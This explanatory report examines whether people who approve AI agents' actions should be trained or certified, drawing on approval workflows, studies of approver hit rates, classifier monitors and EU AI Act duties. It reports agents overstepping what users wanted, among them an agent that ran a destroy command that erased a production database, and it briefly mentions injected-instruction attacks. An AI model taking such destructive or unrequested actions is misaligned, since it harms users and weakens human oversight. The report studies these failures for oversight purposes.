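# Should people who approve autonomous AI actions require training or certification?

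## What does a person do when they approve an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools or machines, while a simple chatbot only produces text. A person asks for a result, such as a tidier database or a working website, and the agent chooses the steps and carries them out by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. In surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up survey in April 2026 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

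Some of these actions are costly, dangerous or hard to reverse if they are wrong. Companies often set up the agent's software to stop and ask a person before taking such high-consequence actions. This message is an approval request, and the person whose consent the agent needs is the approver. An approver is one kind of overseer, which is anyone assigned to monitor an AI system and intervene. Whether approvers should have to qualify for the role depends a good deal on what it involves, and a single request can show most of that.

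### One deletion, from proposal to decision

An employee tells an agent to delete old records from the database. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for a toolkit that developers use to build agents, works through this case.

The language model inside the agent proposes a "tool call", which names a tool (here, one that runs database commands) and gives the exact command. Before the call runs, ordinary software checks it against a list the developer wrote. If the list marks the tool as safe, as it might for reading data, the call runs without review. If the list marks it for review, the software saves the agent's place in the task, pauses, and shows a person the tool's name and the command. In LangChain's example, the command is `DELETE FROM records WHERE created_at < NOW() - INTERVAL '30 days'`, which would delete every record more than 30 days old.

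If the person approves, the software runs the command as written. If the person rejects it, the software skips the command and passes the rejection to the agent, along with any reason the person typed. Some setups also let the person edit the command first. In each case, the agent then continues the task from where it stopped. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes much the same cycle for OpenAI's own toolkit, where a developer can store a paused task and resume it whenever the person's decision arrives.

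The employee asked for "old" records to be removed, and the agent chose 30 days as the cutoff. The approver mainly has to judge that choice, which appears near the end of a line of code.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several product designs that don't require approval for each command. Some ask the person to approve a whole plan at the start. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do limited damage, and ask for approval only when a command would reach outside it.

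Approving an action also differs from checking finished work. A programmer can find mistakes by reading an agent's code, but the code may not show that the agent deleted a file or leaked a password. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

### What the approver would need to know

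The approver cannot tell from the command alone whether the deletion is a good idea. They need to know how many rows it matches, whether those rows are in the live database or a test copy, and whether another system depends on them or a law requires keeping them. It also matters whether the employee had 30 days or five years in mind, and whether there is a backup.

Software practitioners ask roughly these questions, at least when they are paying attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115 more. They weigh the scope and risk of an action, its fit with the task, the environment it runs in and how easily they could undo it. 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than do other things, and 23.4% said they would never allow deletion. One interviewee asks why an agent wants to delete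 something, and prefers to do it by hand even when the reason is good. Still, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and about a third admitted to skimming. People probably overstate how careful they are, so the real share of careful readers may well be lower.

Even careful reading can miss a harmful action, because the screen often doesn't show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. They point out that a request shows a command but not its effects, so a routine-looking command to build a program can also read the user's private keys if someone has tampered with one of the program's components. Among the reports that made clear whether the victim could recover from the harm, 40% described unrecoverable harm. That figure is surely too high for ordinary mistakes, since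 people are more likely to post about disasters than near misses, but an approver still can't assume that a mistake can be undone.

In an example on LangChain's page, a user asks the agent to archive old orders and then delete them, and the agent sends both requests at once. The sample reviewer approves the archive and rejects the deletion until the archive exists. A more careful reviewer would have questioned the archive too, because the file holds only one order, while the database tool in the sample code reports 42 deletions. The numbers are placeholders, but if they were real, 41 orders would be deleted without being archived, and a reviewer couldn't tell that from the deletion request alone.

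Approval requests can be made clearer. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), advises companies to keep requests short and state the risk clearly. It describes a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by adding that a backup command won't change the original database. This should help a good deal with commands the agent has understood. But the sample explanation is in the first person, as the agent's own account, and an agent that has misread the task would presumably explain its misreading just as fluently.

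Even a perfect approval message describes only one step, and a step can be harmless or ruinous depending on what came before it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to judge each decision as an expert in the task would, while keeping in mind the agent's goals, plan, current state and all its past actions. They think current interfaces do little to support this.

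A case from February 2026 shows how much that history can matter. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes using an agent with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud systems according to a file recording what exists. He had switched laptops and left the file behind, so the agent began building duplicates of everything. He stopped it and told it to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive containing the old file, and the agent unpacked it without his noticing, so Terraform's record now described his live system. The agent then proposed running Terraform's destroy command, saying this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting items one at a time. "That looked logical," Grigorev writes, and he let it run. The command erased a course platform's database, which held two and a half years of student work, along with its automatic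 backups. Amazon, which hosted the system, found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

Grigorev told the interviewer for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he teaches Terraform, so he is not a novice. He had switched off the formal permission prompts and gave his consent in conversation, but he faced the same judgement as any approver. He did not know that deleting this type of database also deletes its backups, or that the record had changed a few minutes earlier. A course could have taught him the first fact, but he could only have learned the second by seeing it on the screen or checking for himself.

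### How often the software asks

How many such judgements a person makes depends on a setting that someone else has usually chosen. IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

| Level | When a person must approve | What happens to the row deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action | It waits for approval |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment; the person can also step in at any time | It waits for approval |
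| Agent operates, human approves | Only critical steps or failures, such as deleting a whole database or paying above a set amount | It waits only if the company counts it as critical |
| Agent operates, human observes | Never, though someone may audit the actions later | It runs, and a person may find it in the logs |

IMDA adapted these from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from how capable the agent is, so a company could run the same agent at any level.

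Deleting rows is a borderline case at IMDA's third level, and companies could reasonably disagree about it. IMDA lists permanent deletion of data among the irreversible actions that should need approval. It also recommends training the people who approve these actions and auditing their decisions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, rates deleting rows from a live database a 7 on a scale of harm from 0 to 10, where 10 is irreversible damage to a whole company.

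### Who the approver is

The approver is often the ordinary user who gave the agent its task and answers its requests as it works. Mitchell and colleagues observe that this makes it harder to distinguish the user from the overseer. It also gives the approver an incentive to say yes, since every refusal delays their own work.

In other cases the approver is a professional answerable for the result, such as a doctor, a judge or a database administrator. These people have domain expertise, meaning skill in the work the agent is doing. A company may instead hire an employee to oversee agents that other people use. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone monitoring a patient's conversation with a mental-health chatbot for signs of danger. They note that such an overseer may know how to spot AI failures without being an expert in the task.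 This knowledge is part of AI literacy, a general understanding of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them.

The categories overlap (Grigorev was both the user and the responsible professional), and companies do not always match them sensibly to the action. In the sample code on LangChain's *humanInTheLoopMiddleware* reference page, a request to run a database query is labelled as needing the database administrator's approval, and a request to delete records is labelled as needing a manager's. The more dangerous action therefore goes to the person with more authority, who may well know less about databases. The labels are only text, and the sample code does not check who gives the approval.

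### Telling a good approver from a bad one

Ditz and colleagues, building on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, list four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough about the system and the effects of intervening, have the power to intervene, have control over their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. A qualification bears mainly on knowledge, and a knowledgeable approver can still approve a bad request.

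One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Grigorev's "that looked logical" is probably an example. Automation bias can occur on the first request of the day, while approval fatigue is a decline in attention that builds up over many routine requests. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to go faster.

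Judging an approver requires two measures. The hit rate is the share of harmful or wrong actions that the approver stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless or correct actions that the approver stops. The overall approval rate is a poor substitute. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so a perfect approver would also approve nearly all of them.

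Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 5 are harmful. The approver stops 4 of the 5, along with 50 of the 995 harmless ones. The hit rate is 4/5, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate is 50/995, or about 5%. A colleague who clicks "approve" every time makes the right decision on 995 of the 1,000 requests, while the careful approver is right on only 949. Ranking the two by correct decisions would put the colleague first, even though the colleague stops none of the harmful requests.

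Of the careful approver's 54 refusals, 50 were mistakes. If each mistake wastes five minutes, that comes to about four hours of work, which is worth it if the harmful requests would have wiped a customer database but not if they would have overwritten a scratch file. The hit rate is also very rough because it is based on only five harmful requests. One more catch would have made it 100%, and one fewer 60%. An employer who wants a firmer figure can hide known errors, called seeded errors, among real requests and count how many the approver notices.

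### Four ways to qualify

Training, testing, certification and licensing are different things, though people tend to confuse them, and driving has all four. Training is instruction or practice, such as driving lessons, whether or not anyone checks what the learner took in. A competence test, such as a driving test, assesses whether a person can do a task to a set standard. Certification is a formal statement by an organisation that a person has met a standard. It may be voluntary, like the certificate that an advanced-driving club awards to members who pass its assessment. A licence, such as a driving licence, is legal permission that a person must have to do something, however well they can do it.

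Training, certification and current skill usually go together in driving, but a person can have one without the others. Many people take lessons and fail the test. Someone who passed at 18 may still hold a licence at 60 without ever being retested, so the licence is little evidence of how they drive now.

For the person looking at the DELETE command, training might be an hour-long video about the company's agent. A competence test might give them 200 requests, some with planted errors, and require them to catch a minimum share of the errors without raising too many false alarms. Certification would be a professional body's confirmation that they had met its standard, and employers could choose whether to ask for it. Under a licensing rule, they could not legally approve the deletion without a licence, even if their employer trusted them completely. Grigorev teaches the tool that destroyed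 his database, so he would presumably have passed an exam on it.

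## How often do approvers stop a harmful action?

In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 people each received one request to approve a dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused. A classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block each action, stopped 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic reported these results when it announced that the classifier would replace most approval requests in Claude Code by default.

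### The test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the request would not run the dangerous command.

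With this many people, chance alone would shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way, so any doubts about the figure have to be about what the test measured.

The testers rarely caught commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 6 of those 116 commands, so using them as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

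The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue probably explains some of this decline. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random, and people who click quickly get through more requests, so the late group may have contained more careless people. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even the fresh testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

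### Testers with nothing to lose

Some of the 910 testers may have seen that the command was dangerous and approved it anyway because they wanted to finish the session. They were working in a throwaway environment, so they could not lose a real database and did not have to answer to colleagues.

People say they adjust their care to the stakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of practitioners said they are more careful with requests at work than on personal projects, and 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People are presumably even less careful in a vendor's test environment than on a personal project. But 20.6% said they approve by default and 33.6% said they had grown less careful over time, so approvers can be inattentive in real work too.

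Reviewers with more at stake can be strict enough to reject good work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software to review proposed code changes and paid them a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. METR included some human-written changes that it knew to be good, and LeadDev reports that the maintainers approved only 68% of them. However, reviewing code is a different job from approving a command, and a maintainer may refuse working code because it is untidy.

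Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product that contains the classifier. That is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, but the company chose to compare the classifier with typical users clicking through requests. A database administrator reviewing three commands a day on a live system would be a much more demanding comparison. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found the result believable but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through. He wanted independent confirmation of a separate claim in the same announcement, about attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

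### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless requests, so we can't tell from the 13.6% hit rate whether they could recognize dangerous commands. If they also refused 13% of harmless requests, they were refusing more or less at random. If they refused only 1%, they were distinguishing dangerous commands from harmless ones, though not nearly often enough.

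In the company's usage data, ordinary users refuse only 3% of requests. Since nearly all requests are harmless, their false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. But it would be a mistake to pair that figure with the testers' hit rate, because the testers are different people doing different work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives a false-alarm rate only for the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

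Some of the 52 cases are in the collection because an employee refused the action at the time, so people doing real work do sometimes catch harmful actions. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users know what they meant, which gives an attentive approver an advantage over the classifier. The engineers accordingly call auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who now reviews every action carefully. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

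Other researchers have recorded wrong refusals as well as missed dangers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests about email, documents and purchasing, half of which broke the user's instructions. Twenty of the volunteers used a conventional approval message. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had one group of 34 American adults who don't work in software allow or deny each of 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock.

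| Study | Approvers | Harmful or unwanted requests | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 volunteers using a conventional message | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan | 34 adults outside the software industry | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Wauters | Players of an online game | About 34% | About 66% | From 0% to 100%, depending on the player |

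The hit rates in the last three rows are much higher, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. Bad requests were common, and judging requests was the participants' only task. Hossain and colleagues warn that when violations are rare, habit becomes the main danger. Their 45% hit rate is therefore closer to what people can do when paying attention than to what they would do in ordinary work.

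The hit rate also depends on which actions are defined as bad. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Only 7 allowed the agent to post publicly that the user was travelling. If the call is not counted as a bad action, the group's hit rate rises from 60% to 68%.

Players in the game could catch every threat by blocking every command, which would make their review useless. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

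Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the machine, while Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. The commands differed, and people who choose to play a game about computer security probably know more about the subject than average. The players also knew to expect threats, which may well matter more than any difference in knowledge.

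### What users do with real requests

The 97% approval rate alone can't establish that many users click by reflex, though Anthropic reads it as a sign that they do. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which is more telling. People often reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch danger. But it suggests that people engage with a proposal when they can read it and it affects the result they care about.

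Many users avoid individual approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover tools such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with the requests switched off. Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to the accident in 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of those 105, the software had approved the action automatically, so the users never saw a request, however well qualified they were.

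Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only those from users who had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the classifier.

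This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own settings. The Decoder, reporting on earlier Anthropic research, notes that people give Claude Code more freedom as they gain experience. The classifier's users may therefore have been more skilled, which would make the classifier look better than it is, or they may have attempted harder tasks, which would make it look worse. The percentages also don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because every session in the comparison had already been flagged. Some of the harmful actions in the manual sessions may never have reached a person, because a broad rule allowing Python still applies in manual mode, whereas auto mode suspends it.

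### The shortcuts that experienced developers take

Interviews help to explain why skilled people miss problems. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, talked to 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly, 13 of whom had been programming for seven years or more. They put most of their effort into oversight before and after the agent ran. They restricted what it could do, agreed a plan with it, split the job into small pieces and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent while it was running.

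When they did review the agent's work, they relied on shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was right. They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they tended to trust the agent because they knew too little to check it. One developer, who had released a feature in Go without knowing the programming language a month earlier, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

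Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That is probably fair for code, because a developer can fix a bug found later. The same shortcuts are much riskier when an action could do serious harm. A plan may not mention a deletion, and a program may pass its test even though the agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong person. The remark about Go also suggests that approvers may lack domain expertise, since even a good programmer is a novice in some languages and systems, and an agent makes it easy to work in them.

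The study can't show how often the shortcuts let something harmful through. It relies on what developers said about themselves, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when these developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Anthropic now promotes leaving its agents to run for hours, which makes them harder to watch and mistakes more serious. Early interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers overseeing a coding agent, suggest that people don't always notice their attention slipping, so interviews may miss some lapses.

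### Teachers and the wrong mark

Outside software, a randomised experiment tested whether experts defer to a machine more than to a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was always wrong by three points. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the other half that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

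The task was deliberately easy. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers only had to count them. But when the proposed mark was harsh, the teachers' own marks differed from the fair one by an average of about 1.4 points if the proposal supposedly came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if it supposedly came from an AI system.

After adjusting for differences among the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22% of the error under the human label. The simple difference between the averages is 0.2 points, or 14%. By either measure, the AI label added a little to an already large error, which came mostly from teachers staying too close to the suggested mark under both labels.

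The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks, but the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the pattern to people reading strictness as competence. That is plausible, but the teachers rated the marker's ability only after giving their own marks, so they may have been justifying marks they had already given.

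The AI label clearly affected deference to harsh marks among teachers with postgraduate degrees and those who rated their own technological skills highly. Among teachers with only a bachelor's degree or less confidence in their skills, the effect was small and could have been chance. This is the most awkward result for anyone considering qualifications, and Megalokonomou calls it "counterintuitive and concerning".

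The paper advises caution about the differences between groups because some of the estimates overlap. The analysis also measures how much the AI label changed each group's marking, not how accurate the marking was, so postgraduates could be more swayed by the label than other teachers and still give fairer marks overall. The experiment gives a good reason not to use general education as a substitute for skill at oversight. It doesn't show that training would fail, because neither a master's degree in history nor confidence with computers is training in how to check an AI system. The researchers are now developing a course for teachers on checking AI systems.

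### What a course would have to fix

None of these studies compared trained approvers with untrained ones. Anthropic doesn't break down its results by the testers' experience, so we don't know what share of the dangerous commands the most experienced testers caught. We also don't know whether testers who approved dangerous commands failed to read the requests or read them and failed to recognise the danger. These failures call for different remedies.

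Suppose Anthropic's testers recognised danger in the commands they read as often as the players recognised obviously destructive commands, about 88% of the time. With a hit rate of 13.6%, they must then have read only about 15% of the commands. A course that taught them to recognise every dangerous command would raise the hit rate to only about 15%. Getting them to read half the commands would raise it to 44%, even if they learned nothing new.

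If the testers instead recognised only half the dangerous commands they read, they must have read about 27% of all the dangerous commands, and perfect knowledge would double the hit rate. The case for teaching people about dangerous commands is therefore much stronger under this assumption than under the first, and the published results fit both. The vendor could have distinguished between the two fairly easily by showing each tester the same command again after the session and asking whether it was safe.

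## What does the law already ask of the people who oversee AI?

Lawmakers in several places already require some training for people who oversee AI, but they mostly let employers decide what the training covers and whether anyone has learned from it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. Apart from its bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Organisations and professionals that use these systems under their own authority, which the Act calls deployers, will have to choose overseers who are competent and trained. This duty begins in December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act does not require overseers to pass an exam or hold a licence.

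The Act divides responsibility between the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, the company that uses it. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems and binds the provider. Article 26 binds the deployer. Article 4, on AI literacy, binds both, whether or not the system is high-risk.

### What the system must make possible

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseer to:

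- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The provider of an agent that screens job applicants might show the recruiter why the agent ranked someone low, warn her against relying on the ranking, and let her reinstate the applicant or stop the run. Article 14 doesn't expressly require the agent to wait for her approval before it acts. That matters little for a ranking, which she can reorder, but if the agent has already emailed the rejections or deleted the applications, it may be too late for her to override it. A provider could hardly claim that people can effectively oversee an irreversible action if the system never pauses before taking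 it, so the general duty may well lead to approval requests, though the Act leaves providers to work out whether they are needed.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are probably the settings where a wrong match does the most harm.

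Volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues caught 45% of bad requests. Two approvers who each did as well would catch about 70% between them if their mistakes were unrelated. The real gain from a second person is probably smaller, because two people looking at the same convincing match will tend to make the same mistake.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticize the automation-bias clause for putting the burden on providers, although the bias also depends on the setting in which people use the system. A provider can display a warning, but it doesn't decide how much time a recruiter has for each applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the clause to be hard to enforce and question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of only requiring awareness of it. They want technical standards to draw on research into how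 people work with AI, and deployers to share the responsibility.

Their doubt about awareness seems right. Some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they skimmed approval requests, so being aware of it had not stopped them.

### Whom a deployer may put in charge

Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training are separate requirements. An experienced recruiter who has had no instruction in the screening agent would lack training, while a new employee who has finished the agent's course but can't judge applicants would lack competence. Someone who needs a manager's permission to stop the agent would lack authority. The Act doesn't define "support", though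 it could reasonably include enough time to do the job.

The EU AI Act does not define the "necessary" competence and training that overseers must have. It sets no syllabus, minimum number of hours, examination or expiry date for training, and it creates no register of qualified overseers. The preamble says that competence should include an adequate level of AI literacy, but gives no way to measure it. Article 26(3) also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has specified. One employer could therefore run a two-day course with simulated cases, another could show a half-hour video, and both could claim to comply until an authority or court disagreed.

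The EU AI Act requires overseers to be trained and competent, but it does not require a competence test, certification or licence. A deployer that appoints an incompetent overseer breaks the law, yet nobody has to check the overseer's competence before they start work. The Act is stricter about AI systems. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database, and some systems need an assessment by an outside body. The 2026 amendments created a code for bodies qualified to assess "Agentic AI".

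One reasonable argument for leaving the wording open is that high-risk systems range from exam-marking software to medical devices, and no single syllabus would suit the overseers of both. But the open wording leaves deployers unsure how much training is enough, and they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 26.

A deployer may get some help from the provider, which must offer deployers training where appropriate as part of managing the system's risks. The Act already required the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 14, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the Act, added Article 26. These guidelines could explain what "necessary competence" means for different kinds of system, though they won't bind the courts.

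The law also leaves unclear who counts as an overseer. Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act applies to the people the deployer assigns to oversight. If a company names a compliance officer as overseer while 50 recruiters approve the agent's actions every day, it might argue that only the officer needs the training. That argument would be weak if the provider's instructions rely on the recruiters to catch mistakes, because the deployer has to follow those instructions. But the Act never mentions approvers as such, and the company has an obvious reason to name few overseers.

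### Which agents count as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The Spanish law firm ECIJA, in *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), reports that the Commission still considers agents covered because they typically meet the definition of an AI system. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

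An AI agent can qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the law requires an outside body to assess that product. Or its purpose can fall within the uses listed in Annex III, which cover eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

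Software development is not on the list, so an agent sold only for programming is probably not high-risk. A general agent is harder to classify because it can both edit code and sort CVs. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a whole system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's advertising encouraged them.

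The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts more weight on the user, arguing that the user defines the intended purpose of a multi-purpose tool such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT. The Commission's reading fits the Act's definition better, because the definition refers to the use intended "by the provider". Oddly, though, if a provider advertised a coding agent as a tool for any office task, that reading could require the same competence and training under Article 26(2) for a programmer using it to delete test files as for a recruiter using it to reject applicants.

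Providers will presumably avoid this by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all their materials. A company that still used the agent to screen applicants would be changing the agent's intended purpose, and under Article 25 it could take on the provider's duties as well as its own. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of the year as the target for a final version. The final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

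A company can't avoid high-risk status just by adding an approver. According to Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines*, the Commission's draft treats human oversight as a duty that follows from the classification and doesn't change it. The draft also treats linked agents as a single system, so a company can't avoid the status by splitting a hiring decision among five agents. The Act does exempt some systems that only do limited or preparatory work, and Freshfields, another law firm, notes that a large human role can support the argument that a system qualifies. The exemption is narrow. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that pointing a person to relevant data could count as preparatory, but making a specific recommendation would not.

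The Act therefore sorts systems by their purpose, and a high-consequence action can easily fall outside it. Grigorev's agent erased student work, but he was using it to manage cloud servers, not to admit or grade students, so it would probably not have been high-risk. This table applies the rules to several jobs that an agent might do:

| What the agent is for | High-risk? | Duty to assign competent, trained overseers |
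|---|---|---|
| Deleting old records from a shop's database | No | None |
| Ranking job applicants | Yes, under employment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding whether a person can have a loan | Yes, under essential services | From 2 December 2027 |
| Keeping a public water supply safe | Yes, under critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
| Controlling a medical device that needs outside assessment | Yes, as part of a product | From 2 August 2028 |
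| Stopping a factory machine before it injures someone | Yes, if the machine needs outside assessment | None in the AI Act |

The last row follows from a change in 2026, when Parliament and the Council moved machinery to a list of products, including cars, trains and aircraft, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the separate regulation on machinery. The instructions it was given cover the design requirements, including those in Article 14, but don't mention Article 26. Manufacturers will therefore have to design a machine's AI so that people can oversee it, but the factory using the machine will have no duty under the AI Act to choose a competent overseer. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train people who use dangerous machines, so the gap may matter less in practice.

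### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a use listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Neither Mayer Brown nor Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a change to either article's wording among the main amendments.

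If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain that having one unit on the market by then is enough to qualify for this exemption. If a company sells its first copy of a screening system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards, and the buyers need not assign trained overseers under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

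This exemption suits products that stay the same for years better than it suits AI agents, whose providers may replace the underlying model every few months. Replacing the model could well count as a significant change in design, since it can alter which mistakes the agent makes. If regulators treat it as one, few agents will keep the exemption for long. Otherwise, an agent could become quite different from the version on sale in 2027, and its overseers would still need no training under Article 26.

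Data protection law covers part of the gap in the meantime. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. European data protection authorities have long held that human review takes a decision out of this category only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection would not meet that standard. But the restriction concerns decisions about people, so it has little bearing on someone approving a change to a server.

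### What became of the duty on AI literacy

Article 4 is the part of the Act most likely to affect an ordinary approver, because it covers every AI system that people use at work. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 regulation changed its wording without postponing it. Summaries of the change disagree about whether the duty survived, but the text is clear enough. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side:

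| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What providers and deployers must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
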